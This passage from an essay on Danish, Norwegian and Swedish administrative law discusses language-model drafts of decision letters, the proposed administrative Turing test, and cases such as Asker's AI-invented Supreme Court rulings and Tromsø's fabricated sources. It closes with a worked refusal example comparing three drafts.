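The tax authorities shut down their debt-collection system, EFI, because it had so many errors. *Automatiseret fremfinding af tidligere administrative afgørelser ved hjælp af store sprogmodeller*, a report from a Danish research project, names several causes of the problems with both EFI and Denmark's automated property valuations. The systems did not allow for the complexity of the law, the data were unreliable, and the authorities did not involve the people affected enough. The authorities had also tried to fully automate work that officials used to do by hand.

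The ombudsman's cases on ordinary casework show most clearly what a letter must contain. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) describes two of them. In one, a couple with cerebral palsy applied for artificial insemination and got a refusal that did not say why. The ombudsman held that it should have mentioned the condition and how it affected their ability to care for a child. In the other, a municipality refused to continue paying a man who was too ill to work, and referred to a new health declaration from his doctor. It should have told him how the new declaration differed from the old one and why the difference led to a refusal. No computer caused these failures, but a template that only inserts the date of the declaration would repeat the second one.

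### From caseworkers to managers

Ulrik Røhl was chief of staff at KOMBIT, a publicly owned IT company, before he studied how automation affects good administration. *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration* (Røhl, 2022) draws on interviews with 43 policy makers and practitioners in Danish government and a comparison of four policy areas. Automation tended to support some values of good administration, such as efficiency or carefulness, and undermine others. The harms usually arose on their own, but the benefits seldom did. Senior and middle managers seemed to have little idea how many such effects there were.

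In a manual office, good administration depends largely on the caseworker, who can phone an applicant about an odd figure or rewrite an unclear paragraph. Once a program handles the case, it depends largely on the people who order, specify and maintain the system, who have to arrange for such things in advance and may never meet an applicant. Their managers decide whether anyone on the project knows administrative law, which is presumably why Røhl, in *Styring af myndigheders teknologianvendelse*, proposes more expertise among top and middle managers, along with an expert committee.

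In December 2023, the Danish Institute for Human Rights (Institut for Menneskerettigheder) similarly found that authorities pay too little attention to people's rights when they develop digital systems, and that people may miss out on benefits as a result. It wanted the government and parliament to tighten the requirements.

Design choices also determine whom an authority investigates. In November 2024, Amnesty International reported that Udbetaling Danmark, which pays out many Danish benefits, used up to 60 models to look for fraud. One estimated whether people who claimed benefits as single were in fact single, and another prioritised people with ties to countries outside the European Economic Area for investigation. Amnesty considered the system discriminatory and thought it probably breached the AI Act's ban on social scoring. The authority rejected that assessment and replied that citizenship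 was not sensitive personal data. The dispute resembles the Swedish one over fairness measures, and explaining a final decision would not settle it.

### The same standard for people and machines

In *What's in the Box?*, legal scholars Henrik Palmer Olsen, Jacob Livingston Slosser and Cornelius Wiesener and software engineering professor Thomas Hildebrandt, all at the University of Copenhagen, argue that the law should require the same reasons for a decision whether a person or a model drafted it. They argue that the law need not require an explanation of how the model works inside.

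The paper's example is a parent who stays at home with a sick child and claims compensation for lost earnings. One of the conditions in the Danish statute is that the illness is "serious, chronic or long-term". If the municipality refuses the claim, it has to state the rule, the important facts and the connection between them, such as why this diagnosis falls outside the rule. It does not have to describe what happened in the caseworker's brain or where she trained. An accurate neurological account of her decision could still fail to explain why the law excludes the child's illness, and a list of the weights in a neural network would be no more useful to the parent.

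Sections 22 to 24 of Denmark's Public Administration Act, like Norway's new Act, require the reasons for a decision to include the provisions, the facts and the main considerations behind any use of discretion. Standard wording is allowed where it fits the case. The reasons must also be truthful. The European Court of Human Rights applied a comparable minimum in *Hentrich v. France*, where it found the authority's reasons "too summary and general" for the applicant to challenge them properly.

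Olsen and colleagues compare an official who takes over a machine's draft to a translator who corrects a draft from Google Translate. Google's secrecy about its algorithm does not make the finished translation worse. They argue that the official must be able to answer questions about the draft in ordinary language, and that the authority stays fully responsible. They favour making algorithms more transparent in general, but reject a rule that would keep machine drafts out of public administration until that happens, because nobody demands the same transparency of people.

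The researchers argue that even if officials sign whatever the model proposes, this is a problem only if the drafts are legally worse than human ones. They propose a way to test whether the drafts are worse.

### How the test works

They call it the administrative Turing test, after a proposal by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950. In Turing's version, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The administrative version goes like this:

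1. The authority takes a share of its cases, say 10 percent, and gives each of them to both a caseworker and the model.
2. Both draft a decision with reasons, in a fixed format so that style gives less away.
3. An official who does not know who wrote which draft works from the more convincing one, finalises the decision and signs it.
4. The signed decision goes back to the model as new training material.

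Olsen and colleagues also describe an arrangement without the comparison, in which the authority splits its cases at random. The model drafts perhaps 80 percent of the decisions, caseworkers draft the rest, and an official finalises them all. The caseworkers' drafts keep the model up to date, because a model that learned only from decisions it had drafted itself would go on repeating old practice, even after doctors began to diagnose a condition differently.

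The proposal mixes two standards. In the introduction, the researchers would allow machine drafts only when a caseworker cannot immediately tell them from human ones, but in the procedure, the official chooses the better draft. A model whose drafts are noticeably more thorough might fail the first standard and easily pass the second.

Being indistinguishable from a person is also an easy standard to meet now. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges in Finland completed 36 rounds of Turing's original game with a language model. Their final answer was right in 17 rounds and wrong in 16, and they could not decide in the other three. The official's choice between drafts is the more useful result, though the paper sets no pass mark for it.

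### Convincing drafts with the wrong ground

Suppose the model has learned from old cases that claims from one municipality usually fail, and this pattern leads it to draft a refusal of the parent's claim. The draft cites the right provision and a doctor's statement that the child may recover within a year. If the illness clearly falls outside the statute, the refusal is lawful whatever produced it. But if the medical evidence could support either outcome, the municipality's name has determined the result, and no official can see that from the draft. Olsen and colleagues mention gender, income and even a characteristic way of using punctuation as features an algorithm might pick up.

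People also hide their grounds for decisions. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a GPT model a task from an earlier experiment in which 31 human judges each decided an appeal and explained the decision in a paragraph. Sympathy seemed to influence the judges, but they avoided mentioning it. A few reversed a conviction when their reasoning suggested they meant to affirm it. The model's explanations were about as clear as the judges'.

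This supports the Copenhagen argument in one respect, because it would be odd to hold machines to a standard of candour that judges do not meet. It also exposes a weakness in the test, because the judges' paragraphs did not reveal the influence of sympathy. The researchers found it by varying the case and comparing the outcomes. An authority could do the same with a model, for example by changing the municipality in a file and checking whether the draft decision is still a refusal. The authority would not need access to the model's inner workings, but it would have to do more than read drafts.

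Sarid and Ben-Zvi object that administrative law concerns the reasons an authority actually acted on. They argue that people can give their reasons when asked, so they are not black boxes in the relevant sense. Slosser and Olsen (2025) answer in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* that the law concerns the institution's reasons, and that only the quality of those reasons counts. They argue that an official's private motive may be irrelevant to what justifies the decision, and that people tend to make up explanations for their own behaviour afterwards.

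I think they are right about motives but go too far in saying that only quality counts. In their own 2019 account of Danish law, reasons must correctly state the grounds that led to the decision. A well-argued paragraph added after a model has proposed the outcome does not automatically meet that requirement. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that treating the output of software that explains models as reasons may create false expectations and lead people to rely on it too much. Whether a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer is a separate technical question. The official who signs can still make the reasons true, but only by carefully checking the ground against the file and deciding on that basis.

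The test measures this checking under unusually good conditions, because the official sees two drafts of each case and any disagreement between them is a sign to look closer. Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a year and uses 100 of them for the test. Eight of the model's 100 drafts rest on a wrong ground, and the official notices three. If the model drafts the other 900 cases alone and makes mistakes at the same rate, 72 of those drafts will be wrong. An equally alert official would catch 27 and sign the other 45. Without a second draft to compare, the official will probably catch fewer.

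An authority could improve the test by asking more precise questions than which draft is more convincing. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether a model had carried out each of four steps of legal reasoning in human rights cases, then rated each step against the court's own assessment. This method requires a reliable answer to compare against, which an authority has for some cases, such as those a court has reviewed.

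Separate marks also show where a draft is weak. When language models were tested on the Polish examination for members of the National Appeal Chamber, they averaged 72 percent for factual correctness but less than 40 percent for legal reasoning, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025). Models have become much stronger since then, so the scores are out of date. The study also used a language model to grade the answers, and its marks differed substantially from those of the human committee. An authority that wanted to save time by using a second model to choose between the drafts would first have to show that the model's choices agreed with those of experienced lawyers.

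### Reviewers trained in the same practice

A careful reviewer can still miss an error that the whole office makes. The model, the caseworker who writes the competing draft and the official who compares the two drafts have all learned from the office's signed decisions. If the office has read "long-term" too narrowly for ten years, both drafts will contain the misreading, and the official will pick the more fluent one. The signed decision then goes back into the training data. Sending some cases to human drafters therefore does not help catch this kind of error.

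The test therefore shows whether a model can match the office's practice, but not whether that practice is lawful. To help assess lawfulness, an authority could bring in reviewers from elsewhere. It could also include cases in which a court or the ombudsman later found the office wrong, and check whether the model repeats the office's mistakes.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) agrees with the Copenhagen researchers that administrative law can largely do without an explanation of how the model works. But it would have reviewers examine the whole process, including which factors the designers chose, what data they trained the model on, what went into the individual case, and how the official used the output. Such a review could find an irrelevant factor that isn't visible in the finished draft. This works only if the authority has kept records of these steps.

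### The trial at the appeals board

Nobody appears to have run the administrative Turing test in a Danish authority. But from 2020 to 2024 Olsen led a related project, LEGALESE, which tried out a search tool at Ankestyrelsen, the national board that hears appeals against municipalities' welfare decisions. The tool was meant to show caseworkers the most similar earlier cases, while they still wrote every decision themselves. It covered compensation for lost earnings, as in the example above, and extra expenses for families with a disabled or seriously ill child. Olsen, Højmark-Bertelsen and Schwemer report in *Applying NLP to Support Legal Decision-making in Administrative Appeal Boards* that the team chose not to display the outcomes of earlier cases directly, because caseworkers might have copied them. The team also treated the board's past decisions as a gold standard, an assumption that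 makes shared errors hard to find.

*Automatiseret fremfinding af tidligere administrative afgørelser ved hjælp af store sprogmodeller* describes three rounds of testing against about 10,000 decided cases. In the first, four caseworkers tried the tool on 60 cases and found the matches more or less arbitrary. In the second, the team replaced the language model with a simple method that looks for rare words two documents share, and the results were clearly better but still inconsistent. A newer language model did about as well in the third round. Some caseworkers found nothing they could use, while others found helpful passages, mostly in easy cases where they needed little help.

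The team concluded that texts can be worded alike without being legally similar. Whether an expense is "necessary" depends on the family's whole situation, so the same fact can count in one case and not in another. These models were far weaker than today's, and the project could not train them on the board's own decisions because those contained sensitive personal data. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a current model would do in a blind comparison of drafts.

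Caseworkers noticed that the tool often matched a new case with old decisions from the same municipality, although the municipality has no legal relevance, so the team removed place names from the old decisions. The caseworkers could spot the pattern because they saw which cases the tool had picked. An official comparing two finished drafts in the test would not have seen those cases.

Ashurst, a private law firm, ran the closest thing to the proposed test. It had experts assess case summaries without telling them whether lawyers or AI tools had written them. On accuracy alone, the lawyers scored higher on average, according to Legal Futures' *GenAI helps lawyers overcome ‘blank page syndrome’*. But a case summary doesn't need to justify a legal outcome, and the tools have changed since.

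Olsen now leads a project called LEXplain, which runs until 2028 and involves tax and social authorities in Denmark and Norway. It starts from a more cautious position than the 2019 paper. The University of Bergen's *LEXplain* states that authorities cannot use a technology satisfactorily under the rule of law unless it supports the duty to give reasons. The researchers plan to draw up criteria for good reasons and check real decisions against them. These criteria would give blind reviewers a firmer standard than their own sense of what is convincing.

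### Danish rules on AI in casework

Recent Danish legislation deals mainly with whether authorities may put personal data into AI systems. The data protection authority considers that public bodies need a supplementary basis in national law to do this, and that the basis must be clearer the more intrusive the use is. *Ny AI-hjemmel til kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger i beskæftigelsesindsatsen*, a set of slides from KL, the association of municipalities, presents one such basis for municipal employment services from 1 February 2026. Under this basis, each municipality may choose its own tools.

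Other proposals followed the same pattern. In February 2026, the agenda of Danske Regioner (2026), the association of the regions, included a consultation response on a bill on AI for decision support. Ældreministeriet, the ministry for older people, drafted a bill on AI in elder care that was to take effect on 1 July. Such a legal basis permits an authority to give an AI model the case file, but a poorly reasoned refusal is no more acceptable than before, because the Public Administration Act still applies to the decision letter.

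The government wants to go much further and set up a task force to find out how much public-sector work AI could free up by 2035. Kücüksu and Olsen report that the task force named unclear or outdated legal rules as a significant obstacle, and that the Agency for Digital Government presented a draft response in February 2026.

Borgerrådgiveren (2026), Copenhagen's adviser for citizens, considers that an authority must inform people about automated decisions whether or not Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation applies. The adviser also considers the right to complain to a higher authority generally a suitable safeguard if a human takes part in handling the complaint. How well that safeguard works depends on the reasons given in the first letter.

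The ombudsman has begun to ask about AI before complaints accumulate. On 16 August 2026, Folketingets Ombudsmand (2026) asked the ministry responsible for digitalisation for an account of the state's large-scale AI projects, which include decision support for public employees. He has also asked the municipality of Copenhagen about an AI model, and in particular whether the municipality uses a language model to write text for casework or to draft decisions. He wants to know how the municipality established that it had a legal basis, what it has done about the duty to give reasons, and how well the model can carry out a legal analysis.

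A well-written letter to an applicant would not answer those questions. An authority that buys a model needs to know enough about it to tell the ombudsman what the model can and cannot do, though Olsen and colleagues may be right that the parent in their example has no use for its inner workings.

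## Invented court rulings and supervised AI use in Norwegian municipalities

The Danish ombudsman wants to know how well a language model can carry out a legal analysis. In Asker, a Norwegian municipality south-west of Oslo, officials have already relied on AI to find Supreme Court rulings. On 21 April 2026, Asker's cross-party executive committee met to decide what to do about masked activists who were occupying a municipal building in the Hurummarka forest to protest against a planned explosives factory.

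The committee's papers weighed different responses, including eviction by the police and a lease. They cited three Supreme Court rulings on freedom of expression and property rights, Lien (2026) reported in the national newspaper VG. According to the papers, one of them, HR-2020-2135-A, established that freedom of expression gives nobody an unconditional right to use any property for political activism, but no such ruling exists. Anine Kierulf, a law professor, told VG that none of the three was what the papers claimed.

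The committee found the occupation illegal, asked the activists to leave immediately and requested help from the police. Ivar Granum, a Labour politician who had attended the meeting, learned about the false rulings from VG two weeks later.

### Who answered for the text in Asker

Lien does not name the official who drafted the papers, but the law makes Asker's chief executive, Lars Bjerke, responsible for them. Under section 13-1 of the Local Government Act, the chief executive must ensure that cases put to elected politicians are properly investigated, so that the politicians have a factual and legal basis for deciding. PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025) explains this duty in its review of a similar affair. The committee was responsible for the resolution it adopted.

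Bjerke didn't know about the mistake when VG rang him on 6 May. A few hours later he confirmed that the municipality had used AI to find relevant rulings, and he apologised for the errors in all three references. He maintained that AI had played no part in the casework. This distinction is hard to accept, because finding out what the law says is part of preparing a case, and the results went straight into the papers the committee relied on.

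The municipality upheld the resolution, saying the committee had considered the matter properly and followed the procedural rules. The police had taken no action by 7 May. In June, the columnist Nygård-Hansen (2026) wrote in *KI-skandalene avslører et større problem i offentlig sektor* that the police had refused to help because the legal basis did not hold. If that is right, the resolution remained in force but had little practical effect.

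Kierulf did not object in principle to AI in casework, provided that somebody verifies its output. Verification is difficult for people who are not lawyers and do not check Lovdata, the Norwegian legal database, because much of the text in Asker's papers was half true. Looking up a case number takes a minute and shows whether the ruling exists, but someone has to read the judgment to find out whether the model described it correctly.

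In September, a humanist youth organisation gave Asker its annual prize for lack of critical thinking. It objected most to the municipality using the answer unchecked and then keeping the decision. In *Asker kommune vinner anti-pris for KI-bommert*, Stokke (2026) reports that Bjerke admitted Asker had made a fool of itself. He said the municipality was updating its AI guide and would make sure all staff knew about it. But Asker already had a guide and had offered courses. Bjerke did not mention a new requirement that someone open each cited ruling before the papers go to the politicians.

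### When a false ground makes a decision invalid

A false statement in the reasons does not automatically invalidate a Norwegian decision. Under section 41 of the Public Administration Act of 1967, which still applies, a decision that breaches the procedural rules remains valid if there is reason to believe the error cannot have determined its content. The courts apply a similar test when an authority has misunderstood the facts. The person affected does not have to prove that the outcome would have been different, since a possibility that is not entirely remote is enough. A decision with no basis in law is invalid even if the procedure was careful.

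Suppose a municipality orders a man to remove a shed, citing a provision that clearly prohibits the shed and an invented court ruling. The order probably stands, because the provision alone would have led to the same result. But if the law allows exemptions, and the official refused one only because the invented ruling seemed to exclude it, the official never exercised the discretion the law gave. The man then has a good case for having the refusal set aside.

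Asker's resolution falls somewhere between these examples. The principle attributed to the invented ruling is probably sound in general. Kierulf also said that freedom of expression can protect this kind of protest but must be weighed against the disruption and the burden on others. However, the committee was choosing between several responses, and three Supreme Court rulings in the owner's favour could have made eviction look like the obvious choice.

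To defend the resolution properly, the municipality would have to explain why the committee would have chosen the same response without the rulings. Assuring people that the procedure was sound does not explain this. The simplest remedy would have been to correct the papers and let the committee decide again.

Section 41 also may not have applied directly. It covers decisions in which an authority exercises public power over the rights or duties of particular people. A municipality that asks people to leave its building acts at least partly as an ordinary landowner, and the resolution addressed the masked activists as a group. If the resolution was not such a decision, the activists had no right under the Act to a statement of reasons or an administrative appeal. A municipality must still act on objective grounds when it manages its own property.

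In a comparable case, Norway's Gulating Court of Appeal set aside a district court's order because it suspected that AI had been involved in writing it, according to ABC Nyheter's *Rettsavgjørelse i Hardanger opphevet på grunn av mistanke om KI-bruk* (2026). Rett24's *Kjennelse opphevet etter KI-mistanke* (2026) reported that the order did not mention the plaintiff's argument but recited several arguments that nobody had made.

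Courts follow their own procedural rules, so this is not a precedent for administrative decisions. But someone who has been refused a benefit could rely on the same kind of fault. She can compare the refusal with her application and show that the authority answered the wrong argument, even if she cannot find out how the official wrote the text.

### Tromsø's report on school closures

The best-documented Norwegian case is from Tromsø, the largest city in northern Norway. On 18 February 2025 the municipality began a public consultation on a proposal to close eight schools, supported by a report on research and local conditions. In late March, teacher-training staff at the city's university were preparing a response and could not find several of the works the report cited. They told the press, and the municipality then stopped the consultation and withdrew the proposal.

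Tromsø hired PwC to find out what had happened. The small group that wrote the report had asked ChatGPT to summarise an existing text about school size, and then asked it for sources. The model added references to the text, including some to works that do not exist. PwC lists seven of these works, with authors, years and publishers. Nygård-Hansen reports that the broadcaster NRK counted 11 false sources out of 18, and that an employee had asked for sources supporting fewer and larger schools.

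People also look for evidence to support what they have already written. But someone who searches a library may find none and have to reconsider, whereas a language model can supply a convincing reference to a study that does not exist.

The municipality missed several chances to discover the problem:

- Someone wrote a comment in the working document asking whether AI had generated the sources, but nobody was in charge of following it up.
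- The group began to check the reference list but did not finish. The deadline had moved forward by two days.
- Senior managers received the documents on a Friday, and the group presented the proposal to heads of units the following Monday.

Tromsø had adopted an AI policy in September 2024, midway through the project. Under the policy, employees were never to trust that AI text was correct and had to label any that nobody had checked. The municipality announced the policy on its intranet but gave no training in it. Staff on the project mainly used ChatGPT through private accounts.

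### Did the invented sources affect the proposal?

PwC concluded that the invented sources did not affect the outcome. The municipal council had already decided in 2021 that Tromsø should have fewer and larger schools, and the sources appeared in a chapter on how school size affects quality. PwC considered much the same question as the one under section 41, although it was not assessing whether a decision was valid.

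The conclusion is convincing for the general direction of the proposal but less so for the choice of schools. PwC itself found it unclear what had determined the proposed structure and how the group had weighed the 2021 principles, which also covered teaching quality and children's contact with others their own age. This uncertainty makes it hard to rule out that a particular piece of text influenced the proposal.

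Journalists at the local newspaper iTromsø describe more extensive use of ChatGPT than PwC does. In *Skolen min*, an account of their investigation, Giske, Skog and colleagues (2026) write that the municipality used ChatGPT to generate the whole school report, and that the project leader told it not to check text and sources. According to an iTromsø headline from September 2025, the municipality asked ChatGPT which schools it could close. This does not prove that the answer shaped the list of eight, but comparing the answer with the list would be an obvious step in any review of the proposal.

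The journalists based this on several hundred pages of chat logs, which the municipality first refused to release. It changed its reasons several times and argued that the logs were not documents. The newspaper then discovered that the municipality had sent the logs to PwC. After months of appeals, the county governor, who represents the state and hears complaints against municipalities, decided in the autumn of 2025 that Norway's act on public access to documents covers chat logs.

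This decision is important well beyond Tromsø, but the right of access is useful only if the logs still exist. PwC found that the project group had no archiving guidelines and little awareness of the rules. If an employee uses a private account, the municipality may not know there is a conversation to keep.

According to Giske and colleagues, the director of education and the chief executive both had to leave. The invented sources were only part of the reason. The newspaper had also reported that the municipality might have unlawfully entered into nearly 300 contracts worth more than 200 million kroner, and it linked the chief executive's departure to new whistleblower reports.

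### School closures in Alver and the limits of the duty to give reasons

Alver, a municipality north of Bergen, made a similar mistake. In *Ukritisk KI-bruk truer tilliten til kommunal saksbehandling*, Høybråten (2026), who chairs the municipal sector's ethics committee, describes a report that proposed closing several schools. An annex cited research articles that AI had invented, although the researchers named as authors were real. The local newspaper *Nordhordland* discovered the fabrication. Høybråten mentions an external review only for Tromsø, and it remains unclear how the references got into Alver's annex or whether they influenced the proposal.

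A decision to close a school is a general policy decision, not a ruling on a named person's case, so parents have no right under the Public Administration Act to individual reasons or an administrative appeal. Yet the closure may affect them more than many decisions that carry these rights. They depend instead on the municipality to investigate the matter properly. PwC stresses that municipal casework must be sound, open and verifiable, and that using AI does not lower the requirements.

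Parents can take part in the consultation and read the documents, and three members of the municipal council can ask the state to review whether a decision is lawful. But much depends on someone checking the sources before the council votes. In Tromsø, the university staff checked them while the proposal was still out for consultation, so there was no decision to annul. Asker's committee had already decided when VG checked the rulings.

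If the council had closed a school on the basis of the false research and the municipality had then moved a girl to another school, her new placement would have been an administrative decision, and her parents would have been entitled to reasons for it. The letter could truthfully have given the closure as the reason without mentioning the research behind it. An appeal against the placement would have been unlikely to reopen the decision to close the school.

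### Errors that officials made before AI

Nygård-Hansen thinks it is too simple to blame the technology for what happened in Tromsø and Asker, because people asked the questions, used the answers and passed them on without checking them properly. Officials misread rules and neglected internal controls long before they had language models. In Nygård-Hansen's view, these ordinary errors often do more harm than the AI scandals but get less attention.

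PwC found that the project in Tromsø had no clear mandate, lacked expertise on schools and finance, and put nobody in overall charge of checking the text. iTromsø also reported a hundred arithmetical errors in the documents and several pages copied from old research, problems that people can also cause without a language model.

Muller, who runs an AI consultancy, accepts in *Retningslinjer holder ikke når KI forsterker menneskelig feil* (2026) that people will always make mistakes but argues that AI magnifies the consequences. In Muller's example from Bodø, an employee uploaded six files to the AI service Claude to help analyse sick leave, and one contained sensitive information about 3,580 employees. The employee reported the mistake, and the municipality notified the data protection authority. The case shows how much information one careless upload can expose, but emailing the same file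 to the wrong address could have exposed it too.

Asker is better support for Muller's argument. An official working without a language model may misunderstand or overlook a ruling, but is unlikely to invent one by accident, complete with a case number and a legal principle. Such an invention used to require dishonesty, but an official using a language model can now cite an invented ruling just by working too quickly. Colleagues have also tended to treat a complete reference as a sign that someone has read the source, but that is no longer safe to assume.

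Nobody knows how common such errors are in municipal casework. The cases in Asker, Tromsø and Alver came to light because outsiders checked the references in controversial matters. No outsider checks an ordinary refusal of a parking permit, and the applicant may not think to look up a Supreme Court ruling that the municipality cites against her.

Written guidelines have not been enough to prevent these mistakes. Tromsø had a policy, Asker had a guide, and Bodø had told its staff not to upload sensitive data to Claude. PwC recommended a quality control system that includes a real review of text and references. In Asker, someone other than the author would have had to look up three rulings before the meeting. That would have taken very little time, though a report with hundreds of references would take much longer to check.

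### Child welfare and building permits

Other municipalities have involved the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, before using AI more widely. *Historisk KI-gjennomgang* (Blom, 2026) reported on 15 October that Datatilsynet had concluded that Kongsvinger, Stange and Ringsaker can use AI in child welfare. Datatilsynet's legal director, Erlend Methi, hopes the project's report will help other municipalities that are considering AI. In Tromsø, staff used private accounts first, and a review came only after the scandal.

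Child welfare is a demanding field for such a project because the files can contain health information and statements from children, and a decision may separate a child from their parents. Datatilsynet's conclusion does not guarantee that a decision based on AI output will be correct or well reasoned, and does not automatically cover another municipality with different software or routines.

In a hypothetical case, a caseworker asks a language model to summarise two years of notes. The notes record that a mother stopped drinking in March, but the model writes only that she has a drinking problem. The summary is misleading even if the municipality has a legal basis for processing the data and uses a secure system. The caseworker has to compare it with the notes, and the mother needs to see the statement before the municipality relies on it. If the statement then appears in the reasons for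 a decision, she can challenge it.

Blom reports that Stavanger has automated building-permit cases to free up time for more demanding ones. The article's headline quotes a promise that the system will not become a "black box". Høybråten presents Stavanger as well prepared. It won an award in 2025 as the country's best AI municipality, partly because its work on AI follows a digital strategy adopted by its politicians. The award recognises good preparation but is weak evidence that individual permits are correct.

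If the system applies only rules written in advance, such as a maximum height or a minimum distance to the boundary, it cannot invent a court ruling, but those rules may still be based on a misreading of the planning rules. On a sloping site, for instance, the permitted height depends on where the measurement starts. Once the publication duty in Norway's new Public Administration Act applies, architects and neighbours should be able to check how the system measures height, which would help fulfil the promise about the black box.

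If the municipality automated approvals and left only refusals to officials, as the immigration directorate does with its system Ada, it would not fully protect the neighbours. If one of them has objected, an official may have to assess the objection before the municipality can approve the building.

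## What the duty to give reasons demands of a language-model draft

An official in Sundsvall who has to prepare a case for the municipality's politicians can upload the documents and get back a Word file in the right template, with text under every heading. According to Sundsvalls kommun's *AI för effektivare skrivprocesser* (2025), each heading has its own instruction to a language model, and some instructions use text the model has already written under another heading. The official can ask for a new version of the text under a single heading, and then checks and corrects the whole document in Word. Sundsvall and neighbouring Ånge also intended the tool for investigations in social assistance, where clients return often and it becomes hard to get an overview of their case notes.

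Sundsvall reports that its documents have improved markedly because the instructions cover every rule for each type of document. It gives no figures, and a text can follow every rule about form and still get the case wrong. Linking the headings also carries a risk, because an assessment that builds on the background section will lack any fact the model left out of that section.

### What the tools do in 2026

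Agencies use AI for more than drafting. Försäkringskassan uses it to extract information for the case from incoming documents as staff scan them, according to the agency's March 2026 report. *Svarta lådor och blinda fläckar?* (Enqvist, 2024) examines another of the agency's systems, SAMU, which helps officials find relevant information in medical certificates when someone claims sickness or activity compensation. Both systems affect what the official reads before anyone drafts a letter.

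Municipalities have started by using AI to document conversations. Kalmar kommun's *Konsekvensbedömning enligt dataskyddsförordningen* describes a plan to transcribe recorded speech in child and family cases and arrange the text to fit the template that social workers use. Eslöv tried AI-supported documentation in social services and home health care from December 2025 to April 2026. According to Österåkers kommun's *Utvärdering av pilot med AI-baserad transkribering*, Eslöv's evaluation found that staff spent less time on documentation and felt less stress.

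Norstedts Juridik offers municipal staff a search assistant for legal questions, including staff without legal training who handle social assistance (*JUNO AI för kommuner*). Translation tools are also easy to access, but Försäkringskassan's disciplinary board has referred employees to prosecutors after they used Google Translate at work (Green, 2026, *Använde Google Translate på jobbet*).

AI use in public administration is widespread and will grow. *AI i kommunens tjänst* (Nitzelius, Birath and Vernberg, 2025) found that every Swedish municipality that answered a union survey used AI in some form. Norway's government wants all state bodies to use it by 2030, according to *Bruk av kunstig intelligens i staten* (Juristforbundet, 2026). Neither the survey result nor the target shows how many decision letters contain text from a language model.

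### One refusal in three drafts

Suppose a single mother in Sweden applies for 4,000 kronor in social assistance to replace a broken washing machine. The official has five facts:

- The mother has no money left after rent, food and other regular costs.
- The old machine broke in October.
- The landlord says that tenants can book the building's laundry room three evenings a week.
- A nurse's certificate says that her seven-year-old son wets the bed about four nights a week.
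- Her bank statements show that she bought a phone for 5,000 kronor in August.

Put simply, the rule entitles her to help with a reasonable cost if she can neither pay it herself nor meet the need in another way. Whether the laundry room is good enough for this family is a matter of discretion.

The official shows the mother what the landlord said, and the mother replies that three evenings are too few. The official concludes that three are enough if the family has spare sheets, and decides to refuse. The official then gives a language model the file and asks it to write the refusal. Depending on the instruction, it might produce any of the three drafts below, in which "section X" stands for the number of the provision.

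The generic draft is short:

> The committee refuses your application. After an overall assessment of your circumstances, it finds that you can meet the need in another way. The committee has taken the child's perspective into account.

The fluent draft is much more specific:

> You have applied for 4,000 kronor for a washing machine. Under section X, you have a right to help with a reasonable cost that you cannot meet yourself. Your bank statements show that you bought a phone for 5,000 kronor in August. You could have set this money aside for household needs. The committee understands that a machine at home would make things easier for your son, but this does not outweigh your responsibility to plan your finances. The committee therefore refuses your application.

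The adequate draft contains the official's own judgement:

> You have applied for 4,000 kronor to replace a washing machine that broke in October. Under section X, you have a right to help with a reasonable cost if you cannot pay it yourself or meet the need in another way. We accept that you cannot pay. Your landlord has told us you can book the laundry room three evenings a week. You say this is too little because your son wets the bed about four nights a week, and the nurse's certificate supports what you say about him. He needs a clean, dry bed every night. We judge that three evenings are enough for this if you have spare sheets, and you can apply for help to buy them. We therefore refuse your application.

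| Element | Generic draft | Fluent draft | Adequate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision applied | Missing | Present | Present |
| Decisive facts | Missing | Wrong fact (the phone) | Present |
| Discretionary judgement | Asserted without explanation | Explained, but not the official's | Present |
| Child's best interests | Asserted | Mentioned, not assessed | Assessed |
| Answer to her objection | Missing | Missing | Present |

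Section 32 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an explanation that makes the outcome clear, though it does not list an answer to the applicant's objection as a separate element. If a mother has written that three evenings are too few, a letter that ignores her objection will not make the outcome clear to her.

The error in the fluent draft is the hardest to catch, because every factual statement in the draft is true. Nobody gave the model the official's reason for refusing, so it took a ground from the file. That ground is also weak, because the mother bought the phone two months before the machine broke. If the official signs anyway, she will probably appeal by explaining why she needed a phone and say nothing more about the laundry room, which was the real obstacle.

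### Invented sources and missing facts

None of the three drafts cites a court ruling, but a model could have added one, as happened in Asker. An invented ruling that a shared laundry room always meets the need would be especially harmful here, because it would make the official think she had no discretion. *Judge AI* cites research in which language models gave false information in response to 58 to 88 percent of legal queries. That research dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how often current models do this. A tool that searches a legal database can reduce the risk, but it can still misdescribe a real ruling.

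Missing facts are harder to find than false ones, because the official has nothing to look up. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a large Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know whether families were making progress. The researchers had the language model Llama 3.1 identify which case notes were relevant to the goals in each family's plan, and ran it on their own computers because the notes were sensitive. They compared its answers with labels that people had assigned.

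The model could help staff notice routine progress or gaps in their work. It failed to detect developments that take a social worker's training to recognise, where staff would have wanted the most help. A current model would probably do better than Llama 3.1, which is old, but some of the difficulty lies in the task. Whether a sentence about wet sheets matters depends on what the mother has applied for and how often she can do the laundry.

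A model also cannot use what nobody wrote down. The Swedish parliamentary ombudsman (JO) inspected social services in Pajala, a municipality in the far north. JO's *Inspektion av Socialnämnden i Pajala kommun den 14–16 april 2026* (2026) describes a social assistance decision that referred to a home visit not mentioned in the case notes. In other cases, staff had waited weeks or months before recording what had happened. Even an accurate model summary of those notes would have left out events that staff had not yet recorded.

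*JO-kritik* (Lund, 2026) reported in November that JO has also criticised Försäkringskassan for not documenting what its own doctors tell caseworkers. A doctor's advice can influence a decision without leaving a record that the claimant could respond to. The same can happen when an official asks a language model whether a certificate seems convincing and reads the answer without saving it.

### A phrase where the assessment should be

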